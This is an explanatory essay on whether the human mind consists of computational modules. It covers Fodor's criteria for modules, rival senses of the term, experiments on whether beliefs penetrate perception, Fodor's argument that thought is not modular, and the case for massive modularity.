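# Is the human mind a set of computational modules, and what would that mean for building artificial minds?

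## What it means to call the mind computational and modular

The modularity of mind is the idea that the mind consists, wholly or partly, of distinct components, called modules, that each do a specialised job. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about how many modules people have and which abilities depend on them. The argument usually starts from *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that perception and language rely on modules and that thinking probably does not. The underlying idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who divided the soul into faculties. Later lists of faculties included perception, memory, will, judgement and imagination. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats today's modules as descendants of those faculties.

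The dispute is about the mind's cognitive architecture, the relatively fixed set of connected parts on which its processes run. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth and proficiency of human cognition, because it bears on which parts to build and which to leave to learning.

### Thinking as computation

According to the computational theory of mind, mental processes are computations, which are rule-governed operations that turn representations into other representations. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who speculated in the 17th century that thinking might break down into simple operations that a suitably organised mechanism could perform. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea of computing precise by imagining a device with a tape of symbols and a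 scanner that reads one symbol at a time. The scanner can write a symbol, erase one, or move one step left or right, and what it does next depends only on the symbol it is reading and the machine's current internal state. Turing argued that such a device can carry out any algorithm, meaning any mechanical procedure that a person could carry out on symbols with pencil and paper, without ingenuity at any step.

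According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, defenders of the theory think the mind is literally a computing system that runs on biological tissue, not just that brains resemble laptops. They need not think it is programmable. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but most Turing machines perform one fixed computation. Computationalists also disagree about the kind of computation involved. Fodor described operations on sentence-like symbols, while connectionists describe a network of simple units whose links strengthen or weaken with experience. Some critics reject computation altogether as the wrong way to understand a living, embodied mind.

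The other half of the theory is representation. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does it. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information explicit and obscures other information. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary numerals make it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, point out that the rules of addition apply to numerals, and numerals name numbers. A machine that responds only to the shapes of the marks can therefore get the arithmetic right.

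Marr, who worked on vision, thought that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The top level describes the function, meaning what the device computes and why. The cash register maps pairs of numbers to their sum. It adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and buying nothing should add nothing. Multiplication would fail because a single free item would make the total zero. The middle level describes the representation and the algorithm. To add 37 and 15 in Arabic numerals, we start with the right-hand column, where 7 and 5 make 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the next column, 3, 1 and the carried 1 make 5, so the answer is 52. The bottom level describes the hardware. In a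 machine that adds in binary, a small circuit for each column receives signals *a* and *b* for the two digits and *c* for the carry, each of them 0 or 1. The circuit writes a 1 in the total if *a* + *b* + *c* is odd, and it sends a carry to the next column if the sum is at least 2.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the till, and two tills that always give the same total may use different algorithms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis gives a psychological example, a person who reliably picks the option with the highest expected value. She might calculate every value, use a rule of thumb about the most likely outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average them, and her choices alone may not show which method she used.

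### Abilities and the parts behind them

A capacity is something a person can do, and a mechanism is whatever in the person does it, so a list of what a mind can do does not give a list of its parts. Most people can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and so on without end, but nobody imagines a separate part for each sum. Fodor wrote that a census of faculties is a theory of the causes that lie behind capacities, so two psychologists can agree about everything a mind can do and still disagree about what it is made of. A single capacity can also depend on more than one faculty. Samuels notes that Descartes denied there is any faculty of judgement because he thought judging requires both the will and the intellect.

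Even a perfect record of behaviour would not show how a mind produces it. Fodor imagined two machines that carry out the same instruction, "add *m* to *n*". One does it in a single primitive step, perhaps by measuring voltages, while the other runs through a series of smaller computations. They give the same answers, so anyone who wanted to learn how each one works would have to look inside.

Strong chess players remember the positions of pieces on a board far better than they remember most things, but the advantage disappears when an experimenter arranges the pieces in ways that make no sense. Fodor concluded that people remember what they understand, and that chess players remember positions well because they understand the game, not because they have a special memory for chess.

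Theorists who believe in mental faculties can divide the mind in two ways, which Fodor called horizontal and vertical. A horizontal faculty works on any subject matter. If judgement is horizontal, the same mechanism compares two sonatas, two legal cases or two brands of soap. Plato treated memory as horizontal when he compared it to an aviary that holds birds of every kind. A vertical faculty handles one subject, such as music or mathematics, and uses its own resources to do so.

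The vertical idea goes back to Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the Viennese physician who founded phrenology. Gall held that memory for music, memory for geometry and so on belong to separate inborn faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that there is no general memory. He also believed that the shape of the skull shows the size of these organs, a mistake that ruined his reputation. His main argument for vertical faculties was that people who remember music well may remember geometry badly, which he thought could not happen if a single memory served both. Fodor admired the conclusion but rejected the argument, because a single memory could serve both subjects and still do better in music when the person also has a good ear. A mind could also have some vertical faculties and some horizontal ones, which is roughly how Fodor went on to describe it.

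### Three senses of "module"

Fodor's modules are a modern version of Gall's vertical faculties. Fodor gave nine marks for recognising a module, which appear here in his order. The explanations and examples mostly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or spoken sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right input arrives. English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise, however hard they try.
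3. Limited central accessibility: the rest of the mind gets the result and cannot inspect the working. A listener is aware of what a sentence means and knows nothing of the stages that led there.
4. Fast processing: half a second or less. People who repeat speech while they listen to it lag by about a quarter of a second.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, the system can use its input and its own private store of information, and nothing else that the person knows.
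6. Shallow outputs: the results are cheap to compute and not very theoretical. Vision might deliver "dog" or "chair" but never "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: the system has its own circuitry in a fairly circumscribed part of the brain.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage can remove one ability and spare the others, as when a brain injury leaves someone unable to recognise faces.
9. Characteristic development: the system matures to a timetable. Children everywhere produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

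Fodor, who did not offer the list as a definition, called a system modular if it was so "to some interesting extent". This means that it has most of the marks to an appreciable degree, with encapsulation counting for more than the rest. A system that meets this standard is a Fodor module. Sources differ on where innateness belongs in the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it under the ninth mark, while Samuels lists it separately and so counts ten marks. Fodor, in his rough summary, described modular systems as "innately specified".

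The linguist Noam Chomsky uses the word "module" differently. On Fodor's reading, Chomsky's innate language faculty is a body of information. The child is born knowing, in effect, what a human language can be like, and uses that knowledge to work out the grammar of the speech around her. A module in this sense is something like a database, whereas Fodor's modules are mechanisms. Fodor illustrated the contrast with the finding that people can hold only about seven unrelated items in mind at once. That limit comes from how some mechanism is built, not from a belief that we ought to stop at seven. A person could also have innate information without a-specialized mechanism for using it. She could be born with knowledge about numbers, for example, and reason from it with the same general machinery she uses for other subjects. Samuels reports that other interpreters think Chomsky means something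 still more abstract, a competence, which is an exact description of what a capacity computes, at Marr's top level, and leaves open what parts compute it.

Evolutionary psychologists use "module" in a third sense. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) define a module as a mechanism that natural selection shaped to perform a particular function, or an evolved specialist. Whether it is also fast, automatic or encapsulated depends on what its function requires. They compare modules to parts of the body such as skin, the liver and the eye, which are all specialised but don't fit a single checklist of features. This definition is deliberately much looser than Fodor's, since few people would believe that something like a reflex plans a career. Some of the dispute over modularity has therefore been about what the word means, because a critic who shows that a reasoning process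 is slow or open to outside information has shown that it isn't a Fodor module, but not that it isn't an evolved specialist.

Two of Fodor's marks of modularity, domain specificity and encapsulation, are easy to confuse. Domain specificity concerns what a system works on. A face recogniser that responds to faces and ignores teapots and handwriting is domain-specific, whatever information it uses to identify a face. Encapsulation concerns what information a system can consult while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal when the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. They still look unequal to a viewer who has just measured them. The viewer knows the lines are equal, but the part of the mind that judges length apparently cannot use that knowledge.

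Barrett and Kurzban suggest thinking of a module as a pipe. Domain specificity concerns what enters at the mouth, and encapsulation concerns whether anything leaks in through the walls. They doubt that most of the mind is built this way. The distinction also disappears if every influence on a process counts as an input to it, so defenders of encapsulation have to insist that information a system looks up while processing its input is not part of that input. With that proviso, the two properties are clearly distinct. An internet search engine, for example, does one specialised job but draws on the whole internet to do it.

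### Reading as a test case

Reading is hard to classify under these definitions. It has many of the features on Fodor's list. A skilled reader recognizes a familiar word in a fraction of a second, cannot help reading a shop sign in her own language, and does not know how she does it. In literate adults, a particular patch of the left visual cortex responds strongly to written words, and reading can fail while other abilities survive, as in dyslexia. But writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain system specifically for it, and children learn to read only if somebody teaches them, not on a fixed developmental schedule.

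Reading is modular to an interesting extent if we count how many marks of modularity it has, but it isn't modular by Fodor's summary, because nothing about letters is innately specified. Fodor allowed that learning could in principle produce elaborate and specific structure in the brain, but he thought it unlikely. Reading looks like an example of this, at least on a small scale.

Reading is not a module in Chomsky's sense, because nobody is born with knowledge of spelling, though readers certainly rely on whatever knowledge of language they were born with. It also didn't evolve as a specialized system, but it may use one that did. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that letters happen to meet the input criteria of systems that evolved to identify objects such as tools or animals. They leave open whether such a system develops independently of reading and is then used for print, or whether practice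 with print helps shape it.

Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, defines a system as modular if and only if it is domain-specific. Researchers must then test case by case whether it is also innate, fast or encapsulated. Under this definition, a system devoted to written words counts as a module that people acquire. Calling a system a module therefore no longer implies anything about its origin, but reading suggests that this inference was never safe. The fact that a skill is automatic and localised in an adult is poor evidence that the adult was born with it.

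### Four positions

Fodor holds that perception and language run on Fodor modules, while the central systems, which fix beliefs, reason, plan and decide, can draw on anything the person knows. Defenders of massive modularity reply that the central systems also consist of modules, in the sense of evolved specialists, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Those who see the mind as a general learner hold that an infant starts with its senses and one or a few broad learning procedures, and that most specialised skills, including reading, come from experience. All three camps can accept that the mind computes. The fourth position rejects this and holds that a living creature isn't running anything like a program, modular or not, when it perceives and acts.

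## Fodor's view: specialised senses, unrestricted thought

Fodor called the systems behind perception and language "input systems". They take signals from the sense organs, infer what is probably causing them (a dog, a chair, a sentence of English), and pass the result to the central systems. Fodor claimed that input systems are modular and that central systems are not. A person could accept either claim without the other, and the two have different kinds of support. Psychologists can test the claim about input systems in the laboratory, while the claim about central systems rests mainly on an argument about what good reasoning requires.

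### Perception as a cross between reflex and thought

When a door swings open, the shape it casts on the retina keeps changing, yet the door still looks rectangular. A flat panel of some other shape could cast the same image, so the perceiver must be adding information to what the light provides. This argument had persuaded most cognitive psychologists that perceiving involves inference. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, accepted the argument but thought they had also drawn a second conclusion that does not follow from it.

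A reflex involves no inference, and it doesn't depend on what the creature believes or wants. In Fodor's example, if an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however sure you are that he would never hurt you. Choosing a move in chess does involve inference, and the choice depends on whether the player wants to win, what she knows about the game, and what she thinks her opponent expects her to do. Fodor proposed that perception involves inference, as chess does, but that, like a blink, it goes ahead regardless of most of what the person believes or wants.

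Fodor's opponents were the psychologists of the New Look, a movement that began in the 1940s and treated seeing as continuous with thinking. They reasoned that inferences need premises, that some of the premises of perception must come from the perceiver's background knowledge, and that background knowledge therefore shapes what people see. Fodor pointed out that this leaves open how much of that knowledge perception can use. The example of the swinging door shows that a perceptual system has access to at least some background information, but not that it has access to everything the person knows, which the New Look had assumed without argument.

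Fodor held that a module can use only some of the information in the mind, and that this portion is fixed. He compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module that analyses English sentences, for example, contains a grammar of English. It can use only that grammar and the sounds that reach the ear, so it has no access to whether the speaker is a liar or what she said last week.

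This restriction would explain several other marks of a module. A system that can draw on little information has less to search, so it can finish sooner. In one experiment that Fodor cited, people matched descriptions to pictures shown in quick succession. They were right 70% of the time when each picture lasted 125 milliseconds and 96% of the time at 167 milliseconds. A system that has no access to the person's wishes cannot be stopped by them, so it runs whenever the right input arrives. Its results will tend to be shallow, because a richly theoretical description of a scene would take more information and computing than it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats encapsulation as more basic than speed, automatic operation and shallow outputs. Fodor added that evolution might favour this arrangement because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

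Fodor's shortest argument that perception works this way was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after a ruler shows that they are the same length. Wanting the illusion to go away doesn't help either, so the process that judges length is closed to at least one belief and one desire. Jerome Bruner, a leader of the New Look, had already written that such illusions survive knowledge to the contrary. He considered this a minor detail compared with the inference that perceiving and thinking have in common, whereas Fodor thought it was crucial.

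However, the illusion shows only that perception does not have access to everything the viewer knows. Fodor himself claimed no more than that, saying that the amount of our knowledge that affects how we see is "at most, less than all of it". A module in Fodor's sense has to meet a stricter condition, which is that it uses no information from outside its own store while it works. A visual system that ignored the viewer's measurement of the lines but used a hundred other beliefs would produce the Müller-Lyer illusion just as reliably. To find out whether perception meets the stricter condition, we have to look for cases where information from outside the visual system's store affects what people see.

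### Leaks between the senses, and from sentences to sounds

If a perceptual module is not fully encapsulated, information from other senses may affect it. In 1976 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed the sound "ba" onto a film of a person saying "ga", and people who watched the film heard "da". The philosopher Jesse Prinz later used this result against Fodor, arguing that an encapsulated system for hearing speech should not be affected by the sight of the speaker's lips.

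A defender can reply that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sound and sight. Lip movements would then be part of the module's own input rather than information from another system. The reply is reasonable, since lips do carry information about speech, and Fodor had allowed for something like it in a note to his book. But it draws the module's boundary after the result is known, and it does not work for every illusion. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter brushes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is real. In another illusion, people who see one flash accompanied by two beeps report two flashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no plausible specialised system has both beeps and flashes as its subject matter. The double flash therefore counts against the encapsulation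 of vision in a way that the McGurk effect does not.

It does not show that *beliefs* affect vision. Philosophers and psychologists call a perceptual system cognitively penetrable if the person's beliefs, desires or intentions affect its workings directly, and in a way that makes sense given their content. If I believe that a film will be frightening and shut my eyes, the effect is not direct, because my belief changes what I see only by changing the input. If worry about an exam gives me a headache that blurs my sight, the blur has nothing to do with what the worry is about. An encapsulated system must be cognitively impenetrable, because beliefs are among the things it cannot use. But a cognitively impenetrable system need not be encapsulated. Vision could use information from hearing without using beliefs, and this would preserve the boundary between perceiving and thinking, which mattered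 most to Fodor.

Speech offers a more direct test of that boundary. In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren recorded a sentence about state governors meeting their "legislatures" and replaced the first "s" of that word with a cough. Listeners heard the missing sound as though it were there. They may have done so because they understood the sentence, which would mean that thought had influenced hearing. A simpler explanation is that only one English word fits "legi-latures", and a speech module would surely contain a list of English words.

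Warren and a colleague ruled out that explanation by using a gap that several words could fill. They played "The *eel is on the axle" and "The *eel is on the orange", with the asterisk marking the missing sound. Listeners heard "wheel" in the first and "peel" in the second. A list of words cannot explain the difference, because both words are on it, so something in the rest of the sentence must have determined which word they heard.

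This is the best evidence from speech against Fodor, but it is not conclusive. A defender could say that the module's word list also records which words tend to occur together, so that "axle" brings up "wheel" without drawing on what the listener knows about cars. Word order raises another difficulty, because "axle" and "orange" come several words after the gap. The missing sound was either filled in at the end of the sentence or filled in earlier and then revised. Listeners might have heard a vague noise, understood the sentence, and then remembered the noise as the sound that made sense. In that case the sentence would have influenced their memory but not their hearing.

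### Heavy balls and distant targets

Much research on vision raises the same question of whether an influence acts on perception or on something that comes after it. Experimenters have reported that desirable objects look closer, that an ambiguous figure tends to look like whichever version brings a reward, and that people describe equally bright faces as having lighter or darker skin depending on the race they assign to each face. The colour people report in a grey picture also varies with what they think it shows. If what people say in these experiments describes how things look to them, beliefs and desires deeply influence vision.

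In a well-known 2004 study, Jessica Witt and her colleagues had people throw either a heavy or a light ball at a target and then estimate its distance. Those who threw the heavy ball gave larger estimates. The researchers concluded that the extra effort had made the target look farther away.

In a general reply to research of this kind, published in 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that many of the effects lie in judgement, memory or attention. A person with a heavy ball may say that the target is far away because it was hard to hit, even though it looks the same to them as it would to anyone else. Both explanations predict the same estimates, so the original experiment cannot decide between them, but a 2009 follow-up by Woods, Philbeck and Danoff comes closer. They told participants to base their estimates on visual appearance alone, and the effect of effort did not appear. If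 the heavy ball had changed how the target looked, the effect should still have appeared.

Firestone and Scholl explained other cases by attention. Golfers who are playing well tend to judge the hole to be larger. Things also look somewhat larger and closer when we attend to them, so good golfers may simply attend to the hole more. If so, the hole really does look bigger to some players, which is a larger concession than the explanation by judgement required, but no belief or wish has altered how their visual system works. On this account attention, like turning the head, changes the input to vision but not the processing. People who think attention is part of visual processing will not find that persuasive, and this accounts for some of the disagreement about penetrability.

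The reports about golfers and the heavy ball are therefore weak evidence against Fodor. But the follow-up on throwing tested only one effect, so it does not account for the reports about skin tone or grey pictures, which would each need their own test.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion across cultures

In 1966 Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits reported that Western adults were more susceptible to Fodor's favourite illusion, the Müller-Lyer, than adults in many other societies. At the extreme, according to Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?*, Bushmen from southern Africa saw the lines as almost identical, and so, more or less, did small samples of Suku people from northern Angola and Bete people from the Ivory Coast. Within a society, children were generally more susceptible than adults.

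A popular explanation was that people who grow up among carpentered walls and corners learn to treat certain angles as signs of depth, which produces the illusion. Vision would then depend partly on childhood surroundings. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability of the Visual Input System*, used these findings to question how far Fodor could rely on the illusion. They distinguished two ways in which experience might affect vision. Synchronic penetration is immediate, as it would be if measuring the lines made them look equal. Diachronic penetration takes years, as when a childhood among right angles changes how the adult sees.

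As McCauley and Henrich said, the cultural findings, taken at face value, concern only the slow kind of change. They added that the findings don't show even slow change in adult vision, because the variation seems to arise during a critical period of development. Fodor's claim about encapsulation therefore survives. The findings do challenge his claim about innateness, since a visual system that needs years in a particular environment to reach its adult form isn't simply following a built-in plan. A defender could reply that vision might have blanks for experience to fill in, like the innate knowledge of language that Chomsky describes. Those blanks are why children end up speaking different languages.

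All this assumes that the cultural differences are real and that carpentry explains them. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reviewed the evidence and argued that the illusion is not a by-product of culture. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Part of their evidence, reported in Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, is that the illusion still works when the lines are curved or replaced by dots. If the illusion came from long exposure to straight edges and corners, it ought to fade without them.

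These results count more against the carpentry explanation than against the 1966 measurements, because the differences measured then could be real but have another cause. Researchers have since tested a wider set of illusions on people in British and American cities, a Namibian town and Namibian villages. They report large differences between these groups, some in effects that psychologists had assumed were universal. For now, the safest conclusion is that the Müller-Lyer illusion is poor evidence that culture shapes vision, and that the general question is still open. Even if culture does shape vision, that would not show that an adult's beliefs change what she sees while she is looking.

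### The argument that thought is not modular

Fodor described thinking as everything that perception is not. It is slow, it is largely under voluntary control, it probably depends on widely spread parts of the brain, and it brings together information from subjects that seem to have nothing to do with one another. He also gave an argument that it has to be that way. The argument uses two technical terms, "isotropic" and "Quinean", and in outline it runs as follows:

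1. Central systems fix beliefs.
2. The fixing of beliefs is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An informationally encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So an encapsulated system cannot fix beliefs.
5. Modular systems are encapsulated.
6. So a modular system cannot fix beliefs, and central systems are not modular.

A process of fixing beliefs is isotropic if anything the thinker knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Fodor took the idea from science, where "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we can see the connection. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has pointed to a link between solar physics and the theory of evolution. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because no source of heat then known could have kept it going for longer. That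 looked too short for natural selection to have produced the living things we see, and it troubled Darwin. Physicists resolved the difficulty in the 20th century, when they worked out that nuclear reactions power the Sun. Nobody in Darwin's day could have identified this fact about atomic nuclei as relevant to biology.

"Quinean" refers to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that our beliefs are tested against the evidence as a group rather than one at a time. A process is Quinean if the support for a hypothesis depends on features of the thinker's whole set of beliefs, such as how simple the set would be with the hypothesis added, or how much of it would have to change. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. Astronomers could have given up the law, but that would have upset most of physics, so they supposed that an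 unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, the same reasoning led them to look for a planet close to the Sun. There wasn't one, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. We can't judge how conservative the hypothesis "there is another planet" is from the sentence alone, because that depends on everything else we believe.

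An encapsulated system could do neither of these things. It could not detect that nuclear physics is relevant to biology unless its own database covered both, and it could not measure how a hypothesis affects a set of beliefs it cannot inspect.

### Where the argument might fail

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies only three serious options: to deny that thinking is global in Fodor's sense, that global thinking excludes encapsulation, or that modules have to be encapsulated.

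Fodor's evidence that thinking is global comes almost entirely from science, which he regarded as ordinary thinking on a larger scale. This is a large assumption, because science is the work of many people over many years, with libraries and instruments, and the puzzle about the Sun took more than half a century to resolve. One person deciding whether the milk has gone off uses none of these resources. The British psychologist John Morton made a related complaint in *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary published alongside Fodor's summary of his book. He wrote that Fodor credited his own belief system with an integrity "that I cannot attribute to my own". Many people hold conflicting beliefs for years without noticing.

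This weakens the claim that ordinary thinking is Quinean. If people seldom check a new belief against everything they believe, they do not need a system that can do so. The point has less force against isotropy, which concerns what information a thinker can use, not what she usually uses. Suppose a woman thinks that her neighbours are on holiday because their car has gone. Then she hears that the local garage is waiting for parts, and she concludes that the car is there instead. No list of facts about holidays would have included the garage's supply of parts, yet she makes the connection easily. People miss many such connections, but their ability to make some of them is enough to count against a system that can use only a small, fixed store of information.

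Few people hold that thinking is both global and encapsulated. The claim that a process can draw on anything the person knows nearly contradicts the claim that it is confined to a private store.

Most of Fodor's critics have attacked the link between modules and encapsulation. Barrett and Kurzban define modules by their function, so under their definition a module need not be encapsulated. Carruthers keeps a weaker form of encapsulation. He calls a system narrow-scope encapsulated if it can use no information from outside itself while it works, which is what Fodor meant by encapsulation. He calls a system wide-scope encapsulated if it can use some outside information but not all of it. For example, a mechanism for deciding whom to trust might use a person's past dealings and almost nothing else in memory, and Fodor would have called such a mechanism unencapsulated.

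If wide-scope encapsulation is enough to make something a module, Fodor's argument no longer shows that thought is not modular. How far this answers Fodor depends on what "not all" means. If it means that the mechanism can never use some of the person's knowledge, isotropy is still a problem, since the missing piece may be the one that matters. If it means that the mechanism can use any piece of knowledge but only a little on each occasion, isotropy is no longer a problem. Simplicity and conservatism still are, because they depend on the whole set of beliefs, and a mechanism that samples a few beliefs can at best estimate them roughly.

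The weaker definition also makes it harder to explain why brain damage can remove one ability and leave the rest alone. Fodor modules were appealing partly because they explained this, whereas a mechanism that depends on information from elsewhere in the brain should suffer when the damage is there. Central systems may well consist of modules in some looser sense, but Carruthers's proposal does not refute Fodor's argument that they do not consist of Fodor modules. The weakest point of that argument is its comparison between everyday thought and science.

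The Müller-Lyer illusion is consistent with either kind of encapsulation, because it shows only that some knowledge doesn't affect what we see. If illusions were the only evidence, we could claim no stronger encapsulation for perception than Carruthers claims for thought, and Fodor's sharp contrast between the two would have little support.

### Fodor's pessimism about a science of thought

Although Fodor argued that thought is not modular, he wrote that convincing arguments for non-modularity "should be received with considerable gloom", because modular systems may be the only ones we have a serious hope of understanding. He gave the mock-solemn title "the First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science" to the idea that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

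One of his reasons concerned the brain. Fodor expected distinct structures with distinct jobs where information can flow only along certain routes, but largely uniform tissue where every process can use nearly all the information there is. A neuroscientist looking for the seat of thought would therefore find no particular structure. This was a guess, and later work on neural reuse, the use of one brain region for many different tasks, has blurred the contrast by finding less specialisation in perception than he expected.

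He gave more weight to a reason about method. Scientists make progress by isolating a part of nature that behaves much the same on its own as it does in place. An astronomer can work out the Moon's path around the Earth without considering the stars, because they are too far away to make a noticeable difference. Similarly, a researcher studying an encapsulated system can ignore the rest of the mind. But any belief can turn out to bear on any other. If the supply of car parts can bear on whether the neighbours are in Spain, a psychologist modelling how people reason about neighbours cannot say in advance what to leave out. Fodor later developed this worry into an argument that computation, as cognitive scientists understand it, cannot handle global relevance.

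He thought his colleagues had been hiding the difficulty from themselves. Many of them explained thinking with scripts, frames and special-purpose rules of thumb. A script is a stored outline of a routine situation, such as eating in a restaurant, where the customer expects to sit down, order, eat and pay. Fodor called such devices "jumped-up habits". He believed the field had the mind almost exactly backwards, because it treated perception as free-ranging thought and thought as a collection of reflexes.

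Morton also rejected Fodor's pessimism about whether psychologists can study and describe the central processes at all. The task does look less hopeless if ordinary thinking is less thorough than science. People who rarely consult everything they believe may have habits in what they search and what they overlook that experimenters can discover. The result would be a science of how people actually think, but it would not explain how somebody sometimes sees that the garage matters.

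### What would settle whether perception is encapsulated

Fodor's confidence about the study of perception depends on perception being encapsulated, and experiments have not yet settled whether it is. Many of them measure what people say, which depends on judgement as well as appearance. A convincing case for penetration would need an effect that persists when participants are clearly told to report only how things look. The heavy-ball effect did not persist under such instructions. A convincing effect would also have to persist when everyone attends to the same place. Otherwise, it may come from where people look rather than from how their visual systems process the input.

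Researchers would also have to say beforehand what the module's store contains. Otherwise, a defender of modularity can accommodate any result by enlarging the module, as with lip movements in the McGurk effect, or its database, as with a stored link between "wheel" and "axle". Researchers could avoid this problem by testing knowledge that could not be in the store. An experimenter might tell listeners a story in which the heel of somebody's shoe gets stuck on an axle, and then play them "The *eel is on the axle". Because the story comes first, listeners would already have the relevant belief when they heard the cough, which removes the doubt about word order in the original experiment. If they heard a clear "heel", even when they had to report the sound at once, a belief only a few minutes old would have changed what they heard. If they heard "wheel" while knowing that the speaker meant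 "heel", the result would be an auditory counterpart of the Müller-Lyer illusion. It would also be stronger evidence for Fodor than the original, because it would suggest that the system uses its stock of familiar word pairs and nothing newer.

One such result would not settle the matter for every sense. Fodor treated modularity as a matter of degree, so a few exceptions would not refute him, and speech perception could turn out to be more open to outside information than the perception of length. The double flash already suggests that the senses are less isolated from one another than he supposed. They could still be isolated from belief, and showing otherwise would require repeated experiments in which new, arbitrary beliefs of this kind changed perception in several senses.

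## The view that the whole mind is made of specialised mechanisms

Defenders of massive modularity think that reasoning, planning and choosing a partner depend on specialised mechanisms, whereas Fodor thought that modules did not extend to thinking. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who did most to develop this view, wrote that the mind "resembles a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers" (quoted in Villena 2023, *Massive Modularity*). They expected each computer to handle a problem that hunter-gatherers regularly faced, such as finding food or avoiding predators. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, came to a related view through engineering and described the mind as a society of simple agents.

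Carruthers argues in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* that most of the proposed modules are mechanisms for learning, so the view does not imply, as critics often assume, that people are born with fixed behaviour. A desert ant, for example, can learn the distance and direction of food from its nest, and use that information to carry the food straight home or to come back for more. The mechanism it uses can learn almost nothing else. A child picking up grammar needs very different computations. Both sides accept that people learn all the time, but they disagree about whether people do it with many mechanisms that natural selection shaped separately or with a few general ones.

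### What remains of Fodor's list

In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), the fullest defence of massive modularity, Carruthers said that his modules could not be modules in Fodor's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped speed, shallow outputs, innateness and strict encapsulation, which a mechanism for reasoning is unlikely to have. He kept five features: domain specificity, automatic operation, particular neural structures, hidden inner workings, and the possibility of losing one module while keeping the others. Later in the book he stopped requiring the first two and allowed modules to share brain tissue, which left only the last two features unchanged.

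Carruthers would not require a module to be domain-specific, and an example shows why. He imagines a simple module with which an animal decides what to do. The module takes the animal's strongest desire, P, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then P". If the animal can do Q immediately, it does. Otherwise the module looks for a belief of the form "if R, then Q", and so on. If it finds nothing the animal can do within a set number of steps, it drops P and moves on to the next desire. Almost any belief could appear in such a chain, so the module accepts beliefs on every subject. Carruthers still counts it as a module because it can do so little with those beliefs that it cannot even join two of them with "and".

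Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its function alone, because biologists work out what an organ is for before they decide what structure to expect. They think domain specificity then follows, because a mechanism built for one job accepts only inputs in a suitable form. For example, a mechanism that estimates how many objects are in view needs a scene that vision has already divided into objects. On this approach, the useful question about working memory is what it computes, and there is little point in asking whether it "is modular".

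Wilson (2008) criticises such loose definitions in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*. He compares Carruthers's version of massive modularity to Clayton's, a non-alcoholic drink advertised in Australia with the slogan in his title. If "module" just means "component", he argues, massive modularity is little more than the claim that the mind has many parts, which hardly anyone denies. Wilson thinks a version worth arguing about needs modules that are at least relatively domain-specific and relatively encapsulated. His objection has less force against Barrett and Kurzban, because their definition includes a claim about evolutionary history, which excludes a skill such as reading, however specialised it becomes. But this claim also means that nobody can confirm that something is a module just by examining how an adult's mind works.

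### Why specialists might beat a generalist

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argued that when two problems have different solutions, one general solution will be worse than two specialised ones. For example, a woman who chose a mate by the standards she used to choose food would choose badly. Our ancestors had to solve many different problems, so on this argument natural selection should have given them many specialised mechanisms. Carruthers adds that a general learner would have to take its tasks one at a time, which would cause delays, and would have too many possibilities to search.

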